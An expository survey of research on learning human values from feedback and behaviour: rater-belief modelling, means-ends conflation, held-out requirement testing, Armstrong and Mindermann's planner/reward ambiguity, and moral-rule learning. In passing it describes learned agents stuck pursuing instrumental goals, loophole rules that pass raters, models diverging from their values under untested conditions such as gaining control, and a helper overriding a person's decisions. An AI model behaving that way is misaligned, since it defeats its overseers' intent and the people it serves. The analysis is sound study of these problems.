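A learner could make better use of mistaken ratings if it knew what the rater believed at the time. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A learner that knew the raters believed the hand was holding the ball could conclude that they wanted it to grasp the ball, instead of learning to hover in front of it.

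Lang and Forré describe a piece of behaviour by a list of features, each present to some degree. Call the list of true degrees λ, the list of degrees the rater believes to be present ε, and the list of how much she likes each feature R. Multiplying matching entries and adding them up gives

true value = λ · R and rating = ε · R.

The learner knows λ and ε for each case and has to work out R from the ratings. Lang and Forré prove that no ambiguity remains about the value of any behaviour if the true list for every possible behaviour is a linear combination of the rater's belief lists.

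In their example, a rater evaluates blocks of computer code. The table lists the features she believes each block has. She misses a security vulnerability in block D but notices the one in block E.

| Block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she rates only blocks A to D, she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, so her ratings fit any attitude to vulnerabilities, including liking them. Rating block E too removes the ambiguity. Suppose she gives D a 5 and E a −3. She believes the two differ only in the vulnerability, so she must count a vulnerability as −8. The learner can then work out that D, which has the same true features as E, deserves −3 rather than 5.

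This correction is hard because the learner must know what the rater believed about each block and, to score new code properly, must also recognise vulnerabilities that she would miss. The direct translator was supposed to recognise those vulnerabilities. Lang and Forré also point out that some models of belief are useless, such as one whose only feature is "goodness". It can represent any rater's values and ratings, but specifying it would require already knowing how good everything is.

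Lang and Forré don't require an exact model of the rater's beliefs. A broader model is enough if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity. The second condition is harder to meet with a broader model, which leaves at least as much ambiguity as the true one. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained models, a proposal they call preliminary.

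### Treating means as ends

Raters' choices also depend on their beliefs about the future. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and want to stay healthy. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook her more vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, prove that even slightly confusing means with ends can have the worst possible result.

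They distinguish the *reward* of a state, which measures how good it is in itself, from its *value*, which also counts the rewards it is likely to lead to. Suppose that a learned reward function is a mixture of the two:

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The *degree of conflation*, β, is 0 for a learner that separates means from ends perfectly and 1 for one that mistakes value for reward. Changing the units or adding a constant does not affect β.

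The example has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave has only a small probability ε of succeeding at each step. If it succeeds, it reaches the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the *terminal goal*, where it collects a large reward M before returning to the common state. The three states are like ordinary working days, a day of packing, and a holiday.

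Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. An agent that always moves on spends about 100 days at work for each day of packing and each day of holiday. It earns 99 every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day. Suppose the agent instead follows a learned reward function with a degree of conflation of 5 per cent. With the common state set at 0, a day of packing is worth about 3.9 under that function, because it includes part of the holiday's reward. Continuing to go on holiday averages only about 1.0 a day under the same function, so the agent packs forever. Its true reward is then −1 a day, the lowest average possible.

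With these numbers, the agent still goes on holiday if the degree of conflation is only 1 per cent. But Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation above zero, the agent will stay at the instrumental goal if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Potential shaping also rewards progress towards a goal, but it is harmless because it rewards the agent only once for starting to pack. Conflation rewards the agent again every day it remains at that stage.

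Ordinary training can conflate reward with value. Reward learning commonly assumes that a person comparing two short clips adds up the rewards within each clip, but she may also consider what she expects to happen afterward. Marklund and colleagues show that if she does this when comparing single steps from the same starting state, with enough comparisons to link all the states, the usual method learns each state's value instead of its reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two. This happens because the method uses the wrong model of how people choose. A method that correctly modeled her looking ahead and her expectations could allow for this.

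Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, presumably preferring the ones that made progress towards the key, and the agent that learned from their choices got stuck at the top of the ladder. He also describes an alternative method that adds the expected value of a clip's last state to the clip's score and learns rewards and values separately.

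The theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the most rewarding states occur rarely and an agent can repeat an unpleasant means to them any number of times. They leave a general theorem to future work, and doubt that real learned reward functions will match their simple mixture exactly.

### Testing on requirements held back from training

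Trainers could write many specific requirements, train on some, and test on the others, instead of trying to describe everything they want in one reward function. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) turns this idea into a framework called *Aligned-PAC*, which extends "probably approximately correct" guarantees about unseen cases to unseen requirements.

A requirement has a way to score errors from 0 to 1, a distribution of cases on which to measure them, and a threshold that the average score must not exceed. A self-driving car might have one requirement for ordinary roads and another for rare hazards. The car gets no extra credit for doing better than a threshold, so smooth driving on ordinary roads can't make up for hitting obstacles.

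Let r_t(h) be the average error of a system h on requirement t, and τ_t its threshold. If the system exceeds the threshold, its penalty is (r_t(h) − τ_t)². Otherwise the penalty is zero. The *misalignment gap* is

G(h) = average penalty over the whole family of requirements − average penalty over the training requirements.

A large gap means that the system performs worse than its success in training suggested. A small gap is reassuring only if the penalty on the training requirements is also small, because a system that fails equally everywhere has no gap.

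Their Theorem 1 shows how much testing is enough to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Evaluators draw

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²

requirements at random from the whole family, rounding up, and test the system on 1/ε fresh examples of each. They do the same with N draws from the training requirements and subtract one average penalty from the other. For an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 95 per cent, this takes 3,506 fresh requirements with ten examples each. Counting the training requirements as well, the total is 70,120 examples. In each of the two averages, the luck of the draw can contribute an error of about 0.025, and so can using only ten examples per requirement, which adds up to 0.1.

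An error of 0.1 can leave large violations undetected, because the penalties are squared. Suppose every threshold is 1 per cent and a system errs in 31 per cent of cases for each requirement. It exceeds every threshold by 0.3, so its average penalty is 0.09, and the test couldn't reliably distinguish it from a system that meets every requirement. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also give an estimator that needs fewer examples, with the number growing as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They prove that no method can improve on this rate in general by more than a constant factor.

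A pass-or-fail test needs much less feedback. Suppose evaluators need only know that a system exceeds its threshold by more than 0.1 on at most a tenth of requirements. Another of their theorems shows that 60 fresh requirements with 35 examples each are enough. A system that doesn't meet this standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all 60. The test may also reject a good system, since one exactly at a threshold can exceed it by chance in 35 examples.

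Both tests assume that the system is finished before the evaluators draw the requirements. If developers use the results to improve it or to choose between versions, they need new requirements for the next test, or a calculation that accounts for the choice. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also leave open how many training requirements a system needs before it will meet unseen ones.

Every guarantee depends on the family of requirements, which somebody has to choose. A large family may consist mostly of near-duplicates and miss something important. An AI system could help write requirements, but it might miss the same things as the system under test. In the file example, the loophole rule will pass every requirement that the request rule passes, because raters can score only the cases they see.

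### Can finite testing show what a model values?

In a 2024 article, the philosopher Marcus Arvan goes further, arguing that no finite amount of testing can show which value a language model has learned. A large model can represent an enormous number of functions. For any value that trainers try to teach it, many of these functions match that value on every test so far but depart from it under some untested condition. The condition might be a date, an unusual phrase, or the model's gaining control of something important. Testers can try only a finite number of conditions, and some would be too dangerous to try. Arvan thinks looking inside the model doesn't solve the problem, because researchers have to check their interpretations against the same finite record. He concludes that people can at most hope to control such systems, much as laws and social pressure control people.

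Many functions do fit any finite record of feedback. But a common reply is that if this prevented us from knowing a system's values, it would also prevent us from knowing other people's. A friend's twenty years of honest dealing are also a finite record, and that record is consistent with her valuing honesty only until a very large sum is at stake. If it can't show that she is honest, nobody knows what anyone else values. It seems more reasonable to say that people can know something without excluding every alternative that fits their evidence.

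If finite testing can't establish what a model values, as Arvan argues, it can't establish that incentives will keep working either. A model that has responded to incentives in every trial so far may be following a rule that ignores them under some untested condition. Arvan could accept that people don't know one another's values for certain and point out that this is why societies have laws, but his argument raises the same doubt about controlling a model through incentives.

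Arvan would do better to argue that people start with more information about a friend than about a model. The friend has a similar brain and upbringing to theirs, and they have known many other people who seemed honest and were. This makes the rule about large sums unlikely before they look at her record. Language models are newer and less like us, so a similar record may be weaker evidence about them. But Arvan would then have to give up the claim that finite testing alone settles the matter, because this argument depends on what people already know about how models generalise.

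The friend's record also contains evidence missing from the file assistant's ratings. Over twenty years, people will sometimes have learned what she did when she thought nobody would know, such as handing in a wallet she found on an empty street.

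## Can a person's values be told apart from their mistakes?

A complete record of how a person would act, even when she was sure nobody would find out, doesn't show which of her actions are mistakes, so the interpretation gap remains. Armstrong and Mindermann study a learner that has such a record, in the form of the person's whole policy, and an accurate model of her surroundings. It therefore has nothing left to learn from watching her.

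### A person as a planner and a reward function

A *planner* is a map from reward functions to policies. It represents everything that comes between a person's values and her actions, including skill, habit, forgetfulness and bias. If her reward function is R and her planner is p, her policy is p(R). The learner knows the policy, π, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that

p(R) = π.

Many pairs satisfy this equation. Take a shopper who always chooses chocolate over fruit. Here are three accounts of her:

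| Account | Reward for chocolate | Reward for fruit | Planner | What a helper should buy her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants chocolate and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the item with the higher reward | Chocolate |
| She would be better off without chocolate and always chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the item with the lower reward | Fruit |
| She doesn't care and chooses by habit | 0 | 0 | Takes chocolate, whatever the rewards | Whichever is cheaper |

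All three accounts predict every choice she makes, so a shopkeeper deciding how much chocolate to order can use any of them. But a friend who shops for her while she is ill has to decide which one to act on. The truth may well be more complicated than all three. Perhaps she likes chocolate, wants to eat more fruit than she does, and buys too much chocolate when she shops hungry.

### Any values fit any behaviour

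Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. The shopper's record therefore doesn't exclude any reward function. For example, she could care only about collecting stamps and be very bad at it.

The record also excludes few planners, because any planner that produces π from at least one reward function remains possible. It rules out a planner that makes everybody take fruit whatever they value, but not one that makes everybody take the worst item on the shelf by their own values.

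The theorem also covers what the shopper would say about herself. If she sighs that she ought to eat more fruit, one planner makes her sincere and another makes her merely polite. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to Hume's claim that nobody can deduce what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. In terms of probability, the chance of seeing a policy given a reward function is

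P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. The learner can't calculate it without P(p), the weight it gives each planner in advance.

Even looking inside an agent may not settle the question. Armstrong describes a machine whose entire program is to press one button until an outside observer flips a switch, then press another until the observer flips the switch again. The program fits three different descriptions. The machine may want to press the first button and be coerced by the switch, it may want to press the second and be set free by the switch, or the switch may change what it wants.

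In another example, from an appendix by Armstrong and Mindermann, looking inside the person's brain might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house and will lose only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. She stays in the hand. She may want the money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging by his confidence. Either explanation fits her choice, though for this hand their reward functions are exact opposites. An observer could tell which was right by seeing whether she was working from the cards or from Bob's manner, but would first have to know which signals in her brain represented each.

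### How much a helper can lose

If the record fits every reward function, a cautious helper might look for a policy that does fairly well under all of them. A regret theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann borrow limits how well this can work. For every policy, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), in which Tom Everitt and colleagues study agents whose reward signal may be wrong.

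Suppose the helper makes ten shopping trips and buys either chocolate or fruit each time. A trip is worth 1 if the helper buys what the shopper values and 0 if it doesn't. If the helper buys chocolate c times, its regret is 10 − c if she values chocolate and c if she values fruit. These add up to ten, so at least one is five or more. Buying each item five times gives a regret of five in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case regret any plan can achieve.

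The general proof in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* also pairs each reward function with its opposite. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let the opposite of R be 1 − R. Over t steps, a policy that earns a total of G under R earns t − G under the opposite. Call the highest total that any policy can earn under R M, and the lowest m. The highest total under the opposite is then t − m. The policy's two regrets are

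M − G under R, and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m under the opposite.

Let M and m be the highest and lowest values that a policy can attain under R. A policy's regrets under R and −R add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. M − m is also the largest regret that any policy can have under R. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the theorem that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), similarly shows that if the possible reward functions include enough opposites, every policy gives up at least half of the attainable value in the worst case.

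A reviewer of an earlier draft by Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out that their regret theorem wasn't really new and rightly advised them to focus on simplicity instead. A helper that considers every conceivable reward function is like a learner that treats all rules for deleting files alike, and few people would expect either to do well. A preference for simple explanations might solve the helper's problem by making absurd ones unlikely.

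### Three accounts that are always short

The accounts in the table belong to a general pattern. For any policy π, Armstrong and Mindermann construct three *degenerate* pairs, so called because the planner or the reward function does nothing but copy the policy:

- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. Its partner is a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for doing anything else.
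- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lowest immediate reward. Its partner gives −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else.
- The indifferent planner returns π for every reward function. Its partner gives 0 for everything.

These accounts are all believable for a single choice between chocolate and fruit, but not for someone's whole life. The greedy account implies that she wanted to miss every train she ever missed, the anti-greedy account that she did the worst thing at every moment, and the indifferent account that nothing that happened to her mattered.

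One would hope that a learner that prefers short descriptions would reject such accounts. But a program that produces any compatible pair needs only one more instruction, to apply the planner to the reward function, and it will produce the policy. The shortest description of the policy is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest description of any compatible pair. Once a program has the policy, a few more instructions turn it into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy one needs only a loop that finds the best action and a test of whether an action is the one π would take. Putting the two steps together,

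length of a degenerate pair ≤ length of any compatible pair + c,

where c is the combined length of those few instructions.

This holds only in languages where the instructions are short. Armstrong and Mindermann call such languages reasonable and concede that others exist. For example, someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the shopper's true planner and reward function, and every other pair takes pages to write.

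A similar argument applies to opposite values. Define −p as the planner that does with R whatever p does with −R. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the pair (−p, −R) fits the record whenever (p, R) does. The two pairs differ only by two minus signs, so neither description can be much longer than the other. Suppose the correct account is that the shopper values her health, her friends and chocolate, in that order, and pursues them imperfectly. In an almost equally short account, she hates all three and is very bad at avoiding them.

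Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for every available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the planner has access to the reward function's program, it can detect that the reward function is built from the policy and run the policy only once. Limiting the length of the planner alone doesn't exclude the greedy pair, and limiting the length of the reward function alone doesn't exclude the indifferent one. Requiring the two to be about equally long would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow accounts that explain some situations with one degenerate pair and the rest with another.

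### Is the intended account longer?

None of this shows that a learner would choose a degenerate pair over the *intended* pair, the one people would judge reasonable. A learner would do that only if the intended pair were longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is. This is hard to prove because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable", and a good enough definition would come close to solving the whole problem.

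One of their reasons is that human bias is very intricate. In a well-known experiment, people offered more or less for goods depending on the last digits of their social security numbers, an effect called *anchoring*. A full account of someone's planner would have to specify how strongly anchoring affects her and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would need similar details for every other bias she has.

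Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that judgements of rationality depend on who is judging. In a 1984 study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a standard puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A division of behaviour into values and mistakes would then contain information about the person who made it as well as the person it describes. They also point out that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to make the division, without success.

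Armstrong's *Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour. His *toy model of preference bias and extra information* illustrates this with an auction. A bidder values either milk or dark chocolate at €40 and the other kind at €30. Before each sale, the auctioneer says "60" or "0" at random, then describes the milk chocolate as sweet or the dark chocolate as sour.

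| Number mentioned | Bid for the sweet chocolate | Bid for the sour chocolate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | €50 | €40 |
| 0 | €30 | €20 |

She may prefer milk chocolate, with the number moving her bids by €10. Or she may prefer dark chocolate, with the number having the same effect, the word "sweet" adding €10 and the word "sour" subtracting €10. Each influence could be a bias or a pleasure. She might enjoy naming a price close to a number she has just heard, or enjoy chocolate more when somebody calls it sweet. That makes six possible accounts, two in which she prefers milk and four in which she prefers dark. Choosing one of the six takes about 2.6 bits of information that the bids don't provide.

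We could run another experiment, perhaps letting her choose the number. If she enjoys matching numbers, she should ask for 0, so that she can name a low price and still enjoy the match. If she has a bias and knows it, she should ask for a number equal to what the chocolate is worth to her. But even if she asks for that number, *toy model of preference bias and extra information* points out that we can still call her fully rational by adding a reward for answering that way. Armstrong argues that this addition seems ad hoc only because we already assume a lot about people and money.

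Perhaps so, but this doesn't prove that the patched account is shorter. Every patch adds length, while a single description of anchoring may cover thousands of bids. The greedy pair avoids the patches by copying the policy, but its length then depends on the shortest description of the policy, which may still be the intended account.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, built a reply on that possibility. He starts by arguing that the reasoning proves too much, because it would work equally well against physics. Physicists look for laws L and initial conditions C that together produce E, all the events in the history of the universe:

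L(C) = E.

There are degenerate pairs here too. The universe could have started as an empty void, with a single law that the events E then happen. Or E could itself be the initial conditions, with laws that do nothing. Both pairs can use the shortest program that generates E, so they are at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. The reasons for thinking the intended pair is longer also apply. The real laws and initial conditions are complicated and contain more information than the events do, and physicists have been looking for them for centuries without finishing. If the argument were sound, Occam's razor couldn't find the laws of physics. Kokotajlo allows that this may be true, but doubts that many philosophers of science would accept it for these reasons.

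He then states the hypothesis that Armstrong and Mindermann would have to refute, which is that the intended pair is the shortest way to produce the policy. Everything they prove about degenerate pairs is consistent with this hypothesis. Suppose the intended pair takes a million bits and no shorter program produces the policy. The greedy pair has to contain a program for the policy, so it needs the same million bits, plus perhaps forty for its own planner and reward function. The greedy pair is then within a constant of the shortest, but a learner that halves a program's weight for every extra bit would still favour the intended pair by 2^40, or about a trillion to one.

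Kokotajlo thinks the arguments for the conjecture are weak evidence against this hypothesis. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so the complexity of human planners and values doesn't show that a shorter program could produce the same behaviour. Every way of producing the policy, including the shortest, answers questions that the policy doesn't, so the intended pair isn't special in containing more information than the policy. Scientists don't go through all possible theories in order of length, so their long, unfinished search is little evidence of what such a search would find.

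He suspects the hypothesis is false. A better theory of the mind may divide people into many parts that don't correspond to "planner" and "reward function". People would then debate which parts a helper should serve and which it should try to improve on, and simplicity might not settle the debate. He also worries that some short program might produce a person's policy in a bizarre way, for example by simulating a universe whose inhabitants happen to write the policy down.

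But he gives one example in which simplicity seems to work. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives it publicly, and gives it to ineffective charities. We can say that he does care and list a separate excuse for each fact, or we can say that he wants people to think he cares. The second account is much shorter, and most of us would believe it for roughly that reason.

Armstrong answered the hypothesis by arguing that the intended pair contains information about a person's mistakes that the degenerate pairs lack. The intended pair determines how far her action falls short of the best one in every situation. The degenerate pairs give trivial answers, since she never errs according to the greedy and indifferent pairs and always errs according to the anti-greedy one. So the intended pair must be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both her policy and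 the full list of her errors. Kokotajlo replied that this begs the question, since the list might follow easily from the shortest program for the policy. Armstrong accepted that it might, but said that someone would have to show it and that the failure to find a simple method so far counts against it.

Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved. The two of them disagree about how much more information a learner would need to find the intended pair if it already had the shortest program for the policy. If the brain computed a reward and passed it to a separate planning mechanism, the learner might need only a few bits to locate the boundary between them. A reader of Kokotajlo's reply said he would be astonished if people really had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. This seems a better reason to believe the conjecture than the complexity of human bias,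 because if the brain has no such boundary, somebody has to decide where to draw one.

### Why rival values matter when rival laws don't

The comparison with physics fails for a reason that doesn't depend on the conjecture. Armstrong's *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, but the choice between them makes no practical difference, because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

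Two accounts of a person can make identical predictions but lead a helper to act very differently. A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never taken heroin. On one account, he would rather not depend on coffee and drinking it is a kind of mistake, so a helper might try to wean him off it. On another, his mistake is avoiding heroin, because if he tried it, he would act like someone who wanted more. A helper that acted on this account would get him addicted. Both accounts fit what he does now and what he would do after trying heroin.

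Kokotajlo objected that scientists don't only make predictions but also ask what would have happened in other circumstances, such as whether a war would have started if somebody had posted nuclear launch codes on the Internet. If the only law is that the events E happen, posting the codes would have changed nothing. Choosing the wrong pair can therefore be dangerous in physics too.

This is a good objection, but physicists can deal with it. As another reader pointed out, the same laws apply to different starting points, so the history of the universe contains many examples of what they do. A physicist can often test a new starting point by setting up a similar one and watching what happens. But a learner gets only one policy from each person and never sees the reward function that went into it. To learn a planner as physicists learn a law, the learner would have to see what the same planner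 does with other, known reward functions. Further experiments on the shopper can't provide that evidence, because her policy already includes what she would do in every one of them.

The choice between accounts matters more if the helper can influence the person. Suppose it can show the shopper advertisements that make her buy an expensive brand of chocolate every day. We could say that the advertisements changed her values, or that they made her act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both descriptions fit a complete policy, including her behaviour after each possible advertisement. A helper that adopts the first description will think it is doing her a favour whenever an advertisement works. A helper that adopts the second may conclude, if it thinks she often acts against her values, that she would be better off if it took the decisions away from her.

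### The sign of the reward

Opposite values remain a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. He responded that someone could invert the parts of any scientific theory so that the changes cancel out, and scientists still use Occam's razor. But scientists can use either version of a theory because both make the same predictions, while a helper that infers the opposite of a person's values will work against that person.

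The inverted pair has the two extra minus signs in some languages but not in others, so it is not always longer and less likely. An economist might describe a driver as maximising benefits, while an engineer might describe the same driver as minimising time, fuel use and danger. In a language where "find the minimum" is a shorter instruction than "find the maximum", the shortest pair may be a planner that minimises and a function that measures time, fuel use and danger. A helper that mistakes this function for the driver's reward function and tries to maximise it will look for the slowest and most dangerous route.

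Uncertainty doesn't protect the helper either. Suppose it gives probability w to the reward function R and the rest to −R, and maximises the expected reward. It then acts on

wR − (1 − w)R = (2w − 1)R.

It behaves exactly as if it were sure of R when w is above one half, and as if it were sure of −R when w is below one half. A one-bit difference in the lengths of the two descriptions is enough to decide which.

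We could remove this problem by also assuming that people get more of what they value than they would by acting at random. This assumption is short and plausible, but it doesn't follow from the record, which fits equally well with the claim that the shopper fails at everything. It could also mislead a learner. A reader commenting on Armstrong's post asked what would happen if people's actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A learner that relied on this assumption might conclude that people wanted that future.

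### Ruling out bad accounts by hand

Designers could also try to exclude the other degenerate accounts directly. Armstrong grants that two bits of information are enough to dismiss all three, but he expects the shortest remaining accounts to be nearly as bad, for example one on which the shopper is fully rational except on Tuesdays. Designers would have to keep excluding accounts until only the intended one was left, and he argues that by then they would in effect have specified it themselves.

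A critic in the same discussion thought that obvious constraints would work better than this. He gave the example of picking up a knife that morning and making a sandwich when he could have stabbed himself. A reward function on which he wanted to stab himself is plainly wrong, he argued, and rejecting it also rules out many similar ones. He proposed collecting many such examples and looking for a fairly simple reward function that agreed with them and, combined with a planner, predicted behaviour well. Armstrong replied that he would need to see the constraints written out before he had any confidence in them, and that they would be harder to write than they looked.

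Armstrong predicts that the process ends in writing down the intended account, but this depends heavily on his conjecture. The designers may have to supply most of the answer if a great many bad accounts are shorter than the intended one, though a few broad constraints may be enough if it is close to the shortest. But the sandwich example already relies on something that isn't in the record. The critic chose it because he knew that making the sandwich was one of his good decisions, and a learner can't tell that from knowing only that he made one.

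Armstrong and Mindermann call such additions *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as a value or a mistake and can't be deduced from behaviour alone. Their theorems show that a learner needs at least one, if only to tell a reward function from its negative, but they don't show that it needs many. People must be using some, since they judge one another's motives and mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong compares this to other abilities, such as social skills, that come naturally to people but are very hard to program.

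## How do people learn moral rules from a few examples?

People often agree about which of one another's actions are mistakes, even though they saw few examples of right and wrong as children. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) cite an analysis of conversations which found that parents rarely taught young children moral rules explicitly, and that when they did, they mostly said "no!" or "don't!". Children also seldom hear which cases a rule doesn't cover. Yet even three-year-olds have a subtle understanding of rules, and children tend to extend rules in similar ways, so they must share an inductive bias. Researchers disagree about whether this bias applies to all learning or only to morality.

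### How a few examples can favour a narrow rule

Suppose a father scolds his daughter three times for damaging her brother's toys. He may be teaching her a narrow rule against damaging toys or a wide rule against letting them come to harm. The narrow rule covers four kinds of case, such as throwing a toy. The wide rule covers those four and eight more in which she lets the damage happen, such as leaving a toy out in the rain.

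If he picks his examples at random from the cases that break his rule, the probability of any particular series of n examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / number of kinds the rule covers)^n.

For three examples, this is 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/1,728 under the wide one, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1. If the girl first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now be about 96 per cent sure of the narrow one. Cognitive scientists call this effect the *size principle*. The wide rule becomes less likely because, if it were true, it would be a coincidence that her father never mentioned the rain.

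May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* illustrates the principle with dice. A friend picks one die from a set with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, getting a number below six each time. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but they are about 460 times as likely with the six-sided die as with the ten-sided one.

Both of the father's rules are consistent with all three scoldings, however, and only an assumption about how he chose his examples favors one over the other. If he instead comments on whatever his daughter does, and so far she has only thrown toys, he would have scolded her each time under either rule, so the odds stay even. Real parents are probably somewhere in between, since they are more likely to notice a toy flying across the room than one lying in the garden.

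The same assumption could mislead the file assistant. Of the sixteen kinds of case, the caution rule permits deletion in two, the request rule in four and the loophole rule in ten. Suppose the assistant learns from ten approved deletions and assumes that raters drew them from everything the correct rule permits. It will favour the request rule over the loophole rule by about 9,500 to 1, but it will also favour the caution rule over the request rule by 1,024 to 1. In fact, raters could only have drawn their examples from the two permitted kinds they can see, and all three rules permit both. If the assistant accounted for this, the examples would not favour any of the three rules.

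### Acts and omissions

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues used the size principle to explain why people draw subtle moral distinctions, such as between doing harm and allowing it. The main rival explanations were that emotions produce these distinctions or that people are born with them.

*Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which participants learned a new rule from examples where someone's action caused a certain outcome, and then judged other cases. They applied the rule to similar cases with different actions and outcomes, but not to a person who merely failed to prevent an outcome. They counted omissions as violations only when the examples included omissions.

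*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred an *act-based* rule, which forbids producing an outcome but not allowing it, from just one example of a person causing the outcome on purpose. The size principle may not be strong enough to explain this alone, since a single scolding in the toy example favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. Participants probably expected a rule about actions before they saw any example, and that expectation also needs explaining.

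### Learning what kind of rule to expect

Goodman, who invented "grue", called a generalisation about which generalisations to expect an *overhypothesis*. In his example, someone empties several bags of marbles and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws one black marble from a new bag and concludes that all the marbles in it are black. One marble would normally be weak evidence, but she has learned from the earlier bags that each bag holds a single colour.

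Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, show how a learner could acquire such knowledge by ordinary statistical inference. Their model learns about the colours in each bag and, at the same time, about bags in general. Two numbers describe bags in general: b, the average share of black marbles, and α, which is small if each bag tends towards a single colour and large if every bag has roughly the same mix. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next is also black is

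(1 + αb) / (1 + α).

With b at one half, this is about 95 per cent if α is 0.1 and about 55 per cent if α is 10. The learner estimates α from earlier bags. If she draws two marbles from each of ten bags and every pair matches, the evidence favours single-colour bags over evenly mixed ones by 2^10 (1,024) to 1. She could not learn whether bags are mixed by drawing one marble from each of twenty bags, because she would never see two marbles from the same bag.

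Kemp and colleagues applied the model to an experiment on how toddlers learn words. Linda Smith and her colleagues taught 17-month-olds made-up names for four kinds of object over eight weeks. The two objects of each kind had the same shape but different colours, textures and sizes. The researchers then showed the children an unfamiliar object with a new name, and asked them to pick another of the same kind from three options. The children chose the one with the same shape 70 per cent of the time, although 19-month-olds don't normally show this preference. They had apparently learned both the four names and a general rule that objects with the same name have the same shape.

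Ayars and Nichols think people learn to expect act-based rules in a similar way, because most of the rules they meet are act-based. Each rule corresponds to a bag. In one study, participants first learned either three act-based rules or three *consequence-based* rules, which also forbid allowing an outcome. Those who learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that a further, unrelated rule forbade allowing its outcome. In another study, learning three consequence-based rules had a stronger effect than learning one. In a third, participants who had seen examples of *strict liability* laws, which people can break by accident, were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

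These results show that experience can change what people expect of a new rule, but not that experience created the expectation, since an inborn expectation could also weaken after three exceptions.

### Whom a rule covers

Learners also have to work out whom a rule applies to. Partington and colleagues told 480 adults about an island with two groups of inhabitants. About a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video in which four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, were each labelled as breaking a rule. They then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too.

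On average, the smaller the group in the examples, the more the size principle favours a rule for that group alone. The table compares the adults' answers with those of an ideal learner that starts with no preference between a narrow rule and a rule for everybody.

| Share of islanders in the group shown | Odds for the narrow rule after four examples | Ideal learner's probability that the rule covers the other group | Adults who applied the rule to the other group |
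|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% |

The adults' answers moved in the predicted direction, but the adults extended the rule to everybody far more often than the ideal learner did. Partington and colleagues infer that people have a prior in favour of inclusive rules. They point out that learners need something like it, because the size principle always gives the most support to the smallest rule that fits. If every possible rule started with the same weight, the best-supported one would cover only the examples.

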